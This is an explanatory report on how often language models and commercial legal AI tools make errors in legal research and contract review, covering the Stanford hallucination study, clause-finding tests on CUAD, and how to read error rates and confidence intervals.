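# How Reliable Language Models Are in Legal Analysis, and How to Read Their Evaluations Before Using Them in Law Practice

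## What language models do in legal work and what counts as an error

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers by predicting text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on one. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists legal research, contract review, drafting, case summaries and evidence analysis among lawyers' current uses for them. The risk of errors became widely known in 2023, when a federal court in New York sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The models have improved a great deal since then, but they still make errors, and the lawyer who signs the work is responsible for them.

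### The model and the system around it

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking for the year in which the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. The model will probably give the right year for such a famous case, but for an obscure one it may give a year that only looks plausible. With retrieval, the software first finds the record of the case in a legal database and gives it to the model with the question, so that the model can base its answer on the text.

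This helps, but many errors are still possible. Most search software matches wording, and a passage with similar wording may state a rule that doesn't apply to the court, year or kind of party in question. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis research product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The product returned a real case with a real citation and credited it to him.

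A law firm buys a system that combines a model with search, documents, instructions and settings. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research appeared to run on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, but in a study that tested both, it gave false or misgrounded answers less often than GPT-4 did alone. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, also sold Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only a library of practice guides. It mostly failed by giving incomplete answers or none, while AI-Assisted Research was more often wrong. Settings matter too. Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models, reports a model's accuracy separately for each level of "reasoning effort", which controls how much work the model does before it answers. A buyer therefore can't learn much about a product from a model's published score without knowing what search, documents, instructions and settings were used in the test.

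An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, opening files, running tools and writing documents. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes test tasks for agents published by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. In each task, the agent receives a folder of client documents and an instruction of about fifty words, worded as a partner would write to a junior lawyer, and must produce a finished document.

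A model that works in steps can go wrong in more ways. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, sort the errors of legal agents into 27 kinds. Nineteen concern the law and the facts, such as a wrong deadline or an ignored exception. The other eight concern the process, such as calling the wrong tool, misreading what a tool returned, forgetting something from earlier in the conversation or stopping too soon. They also found agents reaching the right answer for the wrong reason. A lawyer who checks only the conclusion will approve that work, and the same faulty reasoning may give a wrong answer on the next matter.

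### The main jobs

Legal research means answering a question of law and citing the authority for the answer. One question Magesh and colleagues used was whether disability law in the Sixth Circuit (a federal appeals court for several states) requires an employer to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. The answer has to be correct for that court when the question is asked.

Finding terms in contracts is a narrower job. The system receives a contract and a list of clause types, and for each type returns the clause or reports that there is none. A typical question is whether a lease requires the landlord's consent before the tenant sells its business. Much of the published testing uses CUAD, a collection of 510 commercial contracts in which experts marked 41 types of clause.

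Drafting and redlining produce new text. Suppose a supplier returns a customer's standard contract with the cap on the customer's liability deleted. The system must restore the cap in a redline (a marked-up copy showing insertions and deletions) and follow the customer's playbook, the written list of terms the customer accepts, negotiates or refuses. In June 2026, Harvey added 500 tasks of this sort to its Legal Agent Bench, arranged by type of contract and stage of negotiation (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*, 2026).

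Some tasks ask for a whole deliverable, such as a due diligence report, which reviews a company's contracts and liabilities for a buyer before a purchase. One Harvey task concerns the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The agent must search a folder of eight important contracts and many other documents for change-of-control clauses, which give the other party to a contract rights when a company gets a new owner. It must then assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board. In one of the documents, a licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. Such work combines reading, analysis and drafting, and an error in any of them can reach the board.

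### Kinds of error

"Hallucination" is the usual word for a language model's errors, and people who sell these systems have used it loosely. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support it. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. The broader definition is the useful one for a lawyer, but even that leaves out some of what goes wrong in contract work. A fuller list looks like this:

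- Invented source: the system cites something that does not exist. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that is not there.
- Misgrounded answer: the source is real and does not support the answer. In an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, someone who has lost a civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks about the deadline to appeal. The answer is 30 days, with a citation to a genuine rule. That rule covers private parties, and when a federal agency is involved the deadline is 60 days.
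- Wrong or outdated law: Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.
- Omission: a due diligence memo covers eight of the ten risks in the contracts.
- Invented term: a summary reports a cap on liability, and the contract has none.
- Altered condition or number: the contract makes a supplier cover certain claims "except as provided in Section 4.2", and the summary drops the exception.
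- Poor commercial judgement: the system rewrites half of a routine confidentiality agreement that the client wanted to sign that afternoon. Every change is legally sound, and the advice is still bad.

Some of these errors are much easier for a reviewer to catch than others. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) draws on court cases about false citations to sort them into categories, including non-existent cases, wrong page numbers and misquotations. A database search reveals a non-existent case in seconds, but finding a misquotation requires opening the case and comparing the words. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) points out that a model can also have the right document and still misstate the holding (the point the court decided). To catch that, someone has to read the opinion with the client's question in mind. Magesh and colleagues consider these subtler errors potentially more dangerous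 than outright fabrication, which seems right, since people tend to trust a citation when its link works.

Taranukhin and Shwartz define a set of checks for each legal claim. The source must exist, support the claim, apply to the place and situation in question, and be current. The answer must also give the source its correct legal weight, for example by not presenting a dissenting opinion as a ruling. The 30-day answer cites a source that exists, but it fails the checks on support and application. They also point out that refusing to answer doesn't solve the problem, since a system that declines every question avoids false statements but gives no useful information.

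Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they leave nothing on the page to check. *ContractEval* (2025) measures one form of omission by counting how often a model answers "no related clause" when the contract does contain one. A reviewer can find that error only by reading the contract. Commercial judgement is hard to grade because there is often no agreed right answer, and two experienced partners may disagree.

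### Counting errors

Three rates describe how well a system finds things. Suppose a firm has 100 contracts, 20 of which contain a change-of-control clause, and a system sorts them as follows.

| | System reports a clause | System reports no clause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract contains the clause | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Contract does not contain it | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of clauses present that the system fails to report, here 4 of 20, or 20%. Many publications instead give recall, which is one minus the miss rate, here 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of contracts without the clause that the system reports as having it, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of the system's reports that are right, here 16 of 24, or 67%.

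Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 88% here. A system that always answers "no such clause" would be right on 80 contracts and wrong on 20, so it would be 80% accurate but useless. Its false alarm rate would be 0% and its miss rate 100%. Its precision could not be calculated, because it never reports a clause.

Real comparisons show a milder version of the same effect. Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, tested four models on CUAD, where absent clauses outnumber present ones by about two to one. The model with the highest accuracy, 89.0%, missed the most present clauses, 18.0%. The model with the lowest accuracy, 85.6%, missed the fewest, 4.5%.

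Precision also depends on how common the clause is. If the miss rate stays at 20% and the false alarm rate at 10%, but only 50 of 1,000 contracts contain the clause, the system finds 40 clauses and raises 95 false alarms. Precision falls from 67% to 30%. The system's error rates haven't changed, but the person checking its reports will find that most of them are wrong.

All these figures come from samples, and a different 100 contracts would have given somewhat different ones. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range around the measured rate. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, explain the 95%: if one repeated the sampling many times, 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. For a measured share p out of n items, the textbook formula is

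p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 88 right answers out of 100, p is 0.88 and p(1 − p) is 0.1056. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives 0.0325, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.064. The interval runs from about 82% to 94%.

Small legal tests can easily fall outside the formula's limits. Open Oregon's *8.3 Confidence Interval for a Population Proportion*, a statistics textbook chapter, allows the formula only when the successes and the failures both number more than ten. The accuracy figure meets that condition, with 88 successes and 12 failures, but the miss rate does not, because it is based on 4 misses among 20 clauses. The statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an alternative, the Wilson method, which gives a range of roughly 8% to 42% for that miss rate. So a test on 100 contracts cannot distinguish a system that misses one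 clause in twelve from one that misses two in five. Ahmadia and colleagues, some of whom work for the document-review vendor Relativity, warn lawyers about this problem. To measure recall to within five points, a test needs about 385 items of the kind the system is meant to find. If one contract in five has the clause, the test needs more than 1,900 contracts.

The formula also treats every answer as independent, but answers about the same contract can go wrong together. In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, Tekin (2026) tested an older type of model on 102 contracts and counted 1,335 false alarms on 2,938 questions about absent clauses, a rate of 45.4%. The formula gives an interval of 43.6% to 47.2%. Tekin's method, which accounts for dependence within contracts, gives a wider interval of 43.3% to 47.9%.

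The interval around an accuracy score also does not cover contracts unlike those in the test. A narrow interval measured on software licences, for example, is not evidence of how accurate the system is on shipping contracts. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, separates a system's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

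None of these rates measures how much harm an error does. For the buyer in a $458 million purchase, one missed change-of-control clause may matter far more than eight false alarms that a junior lawyer can clear in an afternoon. A company skimming thousands of old supply contracts for renewal dates may prefer to miss a few dates if that means fewer false alarms to check. The scores don't show which errors would matter in a particular job or who would notice them, so anyone weighing a system has to start with those questions.

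## Errors in legal research

In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked the legal research tool Ask Practical Law AI whether the law in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, could stop a person under a domestic violence restraining order from buying a gun. The tool answered yes and linked to one of its practice guides. The answer omitted the guide's report that the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban unconstitutional in *United States v. Rahimi* (2023). The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, so the same answer would have been much more accurate a few months later.

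### From the question to the citation

A system with retrieval answers a legal research question in four steps: it searches, collects documents, writes an answer and attaches citations. Errors can occur at any step.

To search well, a system has to identify the legal issue, which the question may not state. One question in the study, taken from bar exam preparation, asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. Users' own mistakes can also lead to errors. When a question wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, the same tool did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case.

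Other errors involve the documents a system relies on. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding term with an unrelated meaning. Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it described a case about deadlines in the tax court. It also presented a California rule on searching cars for identity papers as good law, citing the case that had overruled the rule. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) treats this as the typical failure of legal systems with retrieval, which tend to cite real documents that are out of date or give only part of the law, whereas earlier systems invented citations.

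In the gun question, the search found a guide that contained the answer, and the error came when the model wrote its reply. Court opinions make this step hard because they often contain long passages that don't state the court's view, such as the losing side's argument, the lower court's ruling and the text of a law the court is about to strike down. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a California court had found a covenant against running a grocery store potentially unenforceable, when the court had reversed a trial judge for saying so. It also stated that a court had recognized users' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. In another answer, it said the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which a state court cannot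 do.

The last step attaches the citations. The gun answer linked to a real guide that contradicted it, and missing citations can mislead too. When asked about a doctrine that lets a court hearing one kind of claim decide related claims, Westlaw's tool stated the rule correctly but added an exception with no citation. The exception's wording matched a Missouri decision in the search results that the state's Supreme Court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product writes its text first, then adds citations and leaves out those to any case that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, sentences without citations may need the most checking.

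### The Stanford study

These examples come from the first systematic test of the research tools that the two main legal publishers sell. Before it, the best-known figures were for models without search. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on direct questions with checkable answers about randomly chosen federal court cases. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 88%, though Magesh and colleagues later quoted the top of the range as 82%. Those models date from 2023, and the figures are now mostly of historical interest, but they gave the publishers a point of comparison for marketing their own tools. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's new tool.

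To check such statements, Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running them, to show that they had not chosen questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 depended on the court or the date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. The researchers pasted each question into each product by hand and also put the questions to GPT-4 without search.

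They then read every answer and coded it as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They also coded each correct answer as "grounded" if its citations supported it, "misgrounded" if its citations failed to support it, or "ungrounded" if its key points had no citation. Grounded answers counted as accurate, refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete, and incorrect or misgrounded answers as hallucinations.

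Some of these choices favoured the tools. A correct but incomplete answer still counted as correct, so the study didn't penalize many omissions. However, the study counted an answer as misgrounded if it relied on an overruled case, even though such a case can be a useful place to start reading.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers |
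|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

In other passages, the paper gives 41% for Westlaw's accuracy and 19% for Ask Practical Law AI's. The last column is calculated by dividing the others, and it matters for Ask Practical Law AI. That tool hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it so often gave no usable answer. When it gave an answer and cited a source, it was wrong nearly half the time. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three, but the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4 on the questions each system answered.

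With 202 questions, the formula from the previous section gives a hallucination rate of about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and about 27% to 39% for Westlaw, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Grading adds some uncertainty. A fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written instructions and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them. That is good agreement for legal work, but it is too low to support fine distinctions, such as between tools with hallucination rates of 17% and 19%.

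Westlaw's high hallucination rate may come partly from the length of its answers, since a single false statement makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. They were 1.6 times as long and were counted as hallucinations 1.9 times as often, so length could account for much of the difference. Even so, users have to check the whole of each answer, and longer answers take more checking.

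The two products also differed in why they hallucinated. The researchers could often infer the likely cause by comparing an answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, compared with 20% of Westlaw's. For Westlaw, the most common cause was faulty reasoning about documents that often looked relevant, at 61%, compared with 28% for Lexis+ AI. (A hallucination could have several causes.) So in 2024, a lawyer checking a Lexis+ AI answer had most reason to ask whether the tool had found the right law, while one checking a Westlaw answer had most reason to read the case itself.

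Accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions, where Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the user. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process rights, Lexis+ AI answered that intentional action can but negligent action cannot, and cited cases for both points. Hallucination rates were high on general questions and slightly higher on questions that depended on the court or date.

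The test was made hard on purpose, and 17% and 33% are not meant as error rates for the questions lawyers ask every day. The questions also lean towards litigation, with bar exam problems, Supreme Court cases, disagreements between appeals courts, and local court rules. For a corporate lawyer who mostly asks about merger agreements or securities rules, the figures are a rough guide at best.

### The dispute with the publishers

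The first version of the study, released in spring 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. It left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the Thomson Reuters product meant for general legal research, because the company had refused the team's three requests for access. Critics fairly objected to this omission, since many of the questions concerned court decisions that Ask Practical Law AI's practice guides may not discuss. Both publishers also said their own data showed lower error rates.

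Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, and they ran the same questions on it in late May. They also rechecked every answer they had coded as a hallucination, which barely changed the earlier results. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study* (2024) reported that AI-Assisted Research answered about twice as many questions accurately as the wrong product had in the earlier test, but also hallucinated about twice as often.

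The publishers also argue that their customers ask easier questions than the researchers did. This may well be true, but it is harder to settle because only the publishers know what their customers ask, and neither had released test results that outsiders could examine. If one customer question in ten were as hard as those in the study and the tool never erred on the rest, Westlaw's overall error rate would be about 3%, which an executive might call "nearly zero". But lawyers most need help with the hard questions, since few need a research tool to look up basics such as the elements of negligence.

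The companies' wording has since become more careful. In 2023 Thomson Reuters said "we avoid" hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. Its more recent *Beyond Chatbots* says only that its CoCounsel Legal product "reduces hallucination risk". When LexisNexis launched a new version of Lexis+ AI after the tests, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection", but still promised that its linked citations were free of hallucinations.

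### Current products

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covers neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor CoCounsel, which Thomson Reuters released that August. No independent retest of the two companies' current research assistants seems to have been published. One reason is the labor involved. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries, so testers have to enter every question by hand, and someone with legal training has to check each answer against its sources. Both companies also stayed out of Vals AI's comparison of research tools, and a third large provider, vLex, withdrew before publication, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The 17% and 33% figures therefore can't be taken as error rates for current products, and there is no good public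 figure to replace them.

The closest thing to a retest covers a specialized feature that both publishers advertise, a tool that compares the law of all fifty states on a topic. That job can take lawyers weeks. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. The answer key was a survey that US Department of Labor attorneys spend over six months compiling. Westlaw's tool scored 58% and Lexis's 64%, while a system that answered yes every time would have scored 50%.

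Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but only half of its yes answers were right. Lexis's tool found only 29% of the provisions, but 69% of its yes answers were right. One question asked which states may deduct food stamp overpayments from a person's unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool named 21 states that were not in the answer key, and 20 of those were mistakes. For some of these states, it mistook a law on deducting child support for one on food stamps.

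This comparison calls for some caution because several of the researchers had also helped build a competing tool, STARA, which scored 83%. They checked STARA's apparent errors by hand and found that it had correctly reported 135 provisions that the Department's attorneys had missed, which raised its score to 92%. They did not check the commercial tools as fully. On the three questions where they did, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms proved right, so a complete review would probably not have raised its score much. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

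Lexis's tool was also inconsistent. When asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. The test was small, but it suggests that lawyers might get more accurate surveys from such tools by asking about a few states at a time.

### Other systems with search

Firms can also build their own research system by connecting a model to a collection of documents. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed eight such systems, which combined two search methods with four models. The questions concerned the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had the worst results. Most flawed answers contained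 a single unsupported claim.

The search method made a large difference even with the same model. On the GDPR questions, 20% of GPT-5's answers contained an unsupported claim when a keyword search supplied the documents, and 36% did when the search matched by meaning. But with the search by meaning, only about 5% of answers contained a claim that the evidence contradicted. The other flawed answers made claims that the reference material neither supported nor contradicted, and some of those may have been true.

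These systems had more trouble with false premises than the commercial tools did in 2024. One question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems described one. On a separate set of GDPR questions written by a legal expert, GPT-5 with keyword search gave flawed answers to 31% of the 26 false-premise questions and 16% of the 32 general ones, though both groups are small. A public registry sounds more plausible than the theft of sunlight, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier study. A busy lawyer's mistaken assumptions are also more likely to be plausible ones, like the registry.

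Searching only a small, carefully chosen collection of documents does not guarantee reliable answers either. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced defenders loaded relevant briefs into NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of documents, and put 100 queries to it. They found problems in 66% of the answers. These included wrong references to the briefs and failures to deal with legal context, so the figure is not comparable with a hallucination rate.

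The strongest models now search, read and search again before they answer. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (August 2026 version) tests such models on 208 private questions about US law written by practising lawyers. Each model can search the web and a free database of court decisions, and has up to three hours per question. An answer counts as correct only if it contains everything on the lawyers' list for that question. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, answered 55.3% of all questions correctly, and 62.8% of those about business and commercial law. It earned 90.6% of the available points overall, so most of its failed answers lacked one or two required elements. Stanford's graders would have passed many such answers, which is another reason not to compare these figures with the 2024 ones. Models released since August may do better.

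The models now have the most trouble reconciling authorities that conflict, such as appeals courts that disagree or state and federal rules that overlap. Every model did worse on those questions, and together they got 20.7% fully right, compared with 28.4% of all questions. Questions about whether a rule is still good law were barely harder than average, and the models got 27.3% of them fully right. In 2024, relying on overruled cases had been one of the commercial tools' characteristic errors. Searching more did not obviously help. Claude Fable 5 made about 40 tool calls per question and GPT-5.6 Sol made about 173, but their scores were nearly the same.

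Scores on Harvey's original benchmark rose from 60% for the leading models of 2024 to 90% for those of late 2025, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), so Harvey built a harder test. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes this test, BigLaw Bench: Research, which Harvey and the data company Snorkel AI made from problems in US case law that leading models could not solve even with web search. In one problem, the buyer of a Delaware company's assets owes the seller further payments that depend on how the business performs (an earn-out). The buyer then folds the business into its own, changes its pricing and moves key salespeople elsewhere, and the system must assess whether this breaches the purchase agreement.

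Toulme's page describes answers that miss a critical step in the reasoning, take a wrong turn in the research, or are too superficial to use. It gives no scores for any model, and a low score would not show how often models err in ordinary research, because Harvey chose problems that models fail.

Harvey also judged that an answer meeting less than 60% of the required criteria is no help to a lawyer. Toulme argues that a slightly wrong analysis still gives the lawyer a head start if it cites the principal cases, but Vals AI argues that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it reads well and leaves out something critical. Which view fits depends on what the lawyer does next. A lawyer who goes on to read the cases loses little by starting from an answer that is 70% complete, but forwarding the same answer to a client could do real harm.

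## Errors in reading contracts

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Yadav and Gurugubelli use one to show why contract terms are hard to report correctly. Slightly reworded, it reads: "Except as provided in Section 4.2, the Supplier shall indemnify the Buyer against claims by third parties relating to products made before the Effective Date."

A summary can get any part of that sentence wrong. If it replaces "shall" with "may", the supplier's duty becomes a choice. Suppose Section 4.2 excludes products that the buyer has modified. A summary without the exception would lead the buyer to expect cover it doesn't have, and one that only repeats "except as provided in Section 4.2" is not much better, because the reader still doesn't know what the exception is. The clause covers products made before the Effective Date, however late the claim arrives, so a summary that refers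 to "claims before the Effective Date" leaves out most of the protection. The Effective Date is also a defined term, and it may not be the day the parties signed. If the summary omitted "third parties", the supplier would seem to be paying for the buyer's own losses as well.

### Finding the clause

Most published tests of how well systems find clauses in contracts use CUAD, a collection of labelled contracts. *CUAD* (2021), the paper that introduced the collection, describes 25 kinds of contract, ranging from a few pages to well over a hundred, with 13,101 labelled clauses. The contracts come from companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training marked the clauses under the supervision of experienced lawyers. Their marks are the answer key, so an "error" in these tests means a difference from those marks.

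Yadav and Gurugubelli gave four models the full text of every contract and asked for all 41 clause types at once. For each type, the model had to copy every relevant passage, including exceptions and cross-references, or report that there was none. Three runs per model produced 249,252 answers.

| Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Found, but with wrong content | Share of present clauses found with the right content |
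|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | 50.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 51.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | 52.1% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | 56.5% | 35.7% |

The last two columns need some caution because they depend on a strict grading method, but the first two involve only whether the clause was there. Gemini 3 Flash rarely missed a clause, but about three in ten of the clauses it reported were not in the answer key, compared with about one in six for Llama 3.3 70B. Both proportions would rise in a set of contracts where the clauses were rarer. A lawyer reviewing a target company's contracts before a purchase would usually prefer Gemini's errors, since false alarms are easier to catch than omissions.

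Llama had the highest accuracy of the four models, but it missed 52.8% of the clauses that set amounts, such as liability caps and minimum purchases, which is much worse than its average miss rate. It found the right content for only 12.1% of these clauses.

*ContractEval* tested 19 models from around mid-2025 on 102 of the CUAD contracts and counted how often they wrongly answered "no related clause." The four proprietary models made this error on between 1.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 7.2% (GPT-4.1 mini) of the clauses present. Firms are also interested in open models, which they can run on their own computers without sending client documents to anyone. The error rates of these models varied far more, reaching 30.6% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B. Turning on reasoning before answering cut the uncompressed Qwen3 8B's rate from 24.8% to 11.0%.

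A low rate on this measure can be misleading. Gemma 3 4B, a very small open model, never wrongly answered "no related clause", but it had one of the lowest F1 scores in the test, 0.188 against 0.641 for GPT-4.1. F1 combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma probably got both results because it nearly always returned some passage, relevant or not.

Incomplete answers are more common than wrong "no related clause" answers. *ContractEval* counts a clause as found only if the answer covers the whole passage marked in CUAD. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it met this standard for about 69% of the clauses present. It wrongly answered "no related clause" for 7%, so for roughly a quarter, its answer left out at least part of the marked text. The missing text could include an exception to an indemnity.

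Rare clauses were the hardest. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 score of around 0.9 for the names of the parties and the governing law, but nearly zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property, and the notice needed to stop a contract from renewing. These clauses can cost a client a great deal of money. However, 102 contracts contain few examples of a rare clause, so a score of zero can come from a single document. For example, Tekin's older model missed all five passages on source code escrow (in which a third party holds a supplier's software code in case the supplier fails), and all five were in one contract.

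Tekin's results also show that a low miss rate can require a lot of extra reading. The model recovered 82.2% of the marked passages, but it returned about 14 candidates for each one it recovered, so many that a reviewer might do as well to read the full contract.

### Getting the clause right

When a model found a clause, Yadav and Gurugubelli had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare its answer with the passage marked in CUAD. They told the judge to reject an answer if any amount, date or exception differed, or if "may" had replaced "shall". By this standard, the models got the content wrong for 51% to 57% of the clauses they found, depending on the model. The error rate varied much more by kind of term than by model.

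| Kind of term | Examples | Content errors among clauses found |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts | Liability cap, minimum purchase | 67–74% |
| Obligations and rights | Non-compete, exclusivity, change of control | 65–74% |
| Basic facts | Parties, governing law | 36–47% |
| Dates and periods | Expiry, renewal, warranty period | 29–35% |

The rate for obligations is high because a non-compete clause, for example, may have a trigger, a territory, a time limit and several exceptions, while an expiry date is usually one value that a model can copy. The rate also varied widely among obligations. Averaged over the four models, it was 42.7% for the right to end a contract without cause, 68.3% for change of control, and 88.6% for duties that continue after the contract ends.

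The high rate for amounts is more surprising, since an amount should be as easy to copy as a date. Yadav and Gurugubelli suspect that models fall back on common figures, such as liability caps of $5 million or $10 million, even when the instructions warn against it. The instructions may also explain part of the rate. CUAD counts a time limit on bringing claims as a cap on liability. The researchers' prompt repeated that definition but added a note that the clause must state a maximum amount or a formula. A model that followed the note would have departed from the answer key on time limits.

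Two models with the same error rate can also make opposite kinds of errors. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 32B both had content errors in about 52% of the clauses they found. Qwen left out a condition in 23.7% of its errors, while GPT-5.2 added one in 21.0% of its errors. Yadav and Gurugubelli calculate an index by subtracting the share of errors that omit a condition from the share that add one. GPT-5.2 scored +0.16, Gemini 3 Flash −0.02, Llama −0.19 and Qwen −0.20.

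Omissions and inventions in a summary have different consequences. Suppose a company has promised not to compete within 50 miles of a certain store. If a summary omits the distance, a buyer would think the company can't open a store anywhere. If a summary invents a liability cap, the client will think its possible loss is limited when it is not. Yadav and Gurugubelli consider inventions the safer kind of error for compliance work, because a reviewer can see and reject them. But the reviewer can do so only by comparing the summary with the contract, and Yadav and Gurugubelli also warn that a client might rely on an invented cap for months.

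The 52% figure rests on the verdicts of one model judge, which nobody checked against a lawyer's, so it does not mean that a lawyer would have been misled about half of the clauses. The judge was given only the model's answer and the passage the students had marked, not the full contract. The researchers had told the models to copy out every exception, condition and cross-reference, so if the students had marked a shorter passage, an accurate but fuller answer could have counted as wrong.

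The judge classed 62% to 71% of the errors as errors of "scope", meaning roughly that the answer covered the wrong aspect or extent of the term. Some of these may be disagreements about where a clause begins and ends, but others are real errors that matter a lot, such as omitting a territorial limit. Counting none of the scope errors would lower the 52% to between 15% and 20%, which gives an idea of how much the figure depends on the grading. The grading may also explain part of the gap between obligations and dates, because a long clause leaves more room for disagreement about its boundaries.

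Yadav and Gurugubelli also tested whether more checking by models would help. They had copies of a fifth model, Gemma 4 26B, debate each answer, with one raising challenges, one defending the answer with quotations, and others searching the contract again and making the decision. On 120 contracts, the number of invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but the number of clauses with wrong content only fell from 642 to 641. This was a single run with one model, but the pattern is plausible because checking that a clause exists is fairly easy, while a copy of the same model is likely to misread the clause in the same way.

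A lawyer reviewing a contract also has to notice the problems a clause creates for the client. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tests this on Japanese contracts. The model receives a scenario and a clause proposed by the other side. It must identify the risks and the points to negotiate, then suggest better wording. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of 2026, covered 47.8% of the points on checklists drawn from an official commentary. Opus also graded the answers, and an answer may make good points that the commentary doesn't mention. Even so, a lawyer who relied on such an answer would probably miss some risks described as important in the commentary.

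Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave ten newer models a set of contract-understanding tests in *Thomson*, a report on a model built by Thomson Reuters. Scores ranged from 68.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 77.2% for Kimi K3, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.4%. These averages are less informative about the errors discussed here because they don't separate missed clauses from invented ones, or errors about dates from errors about indemnities.

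### The pull of the usual term

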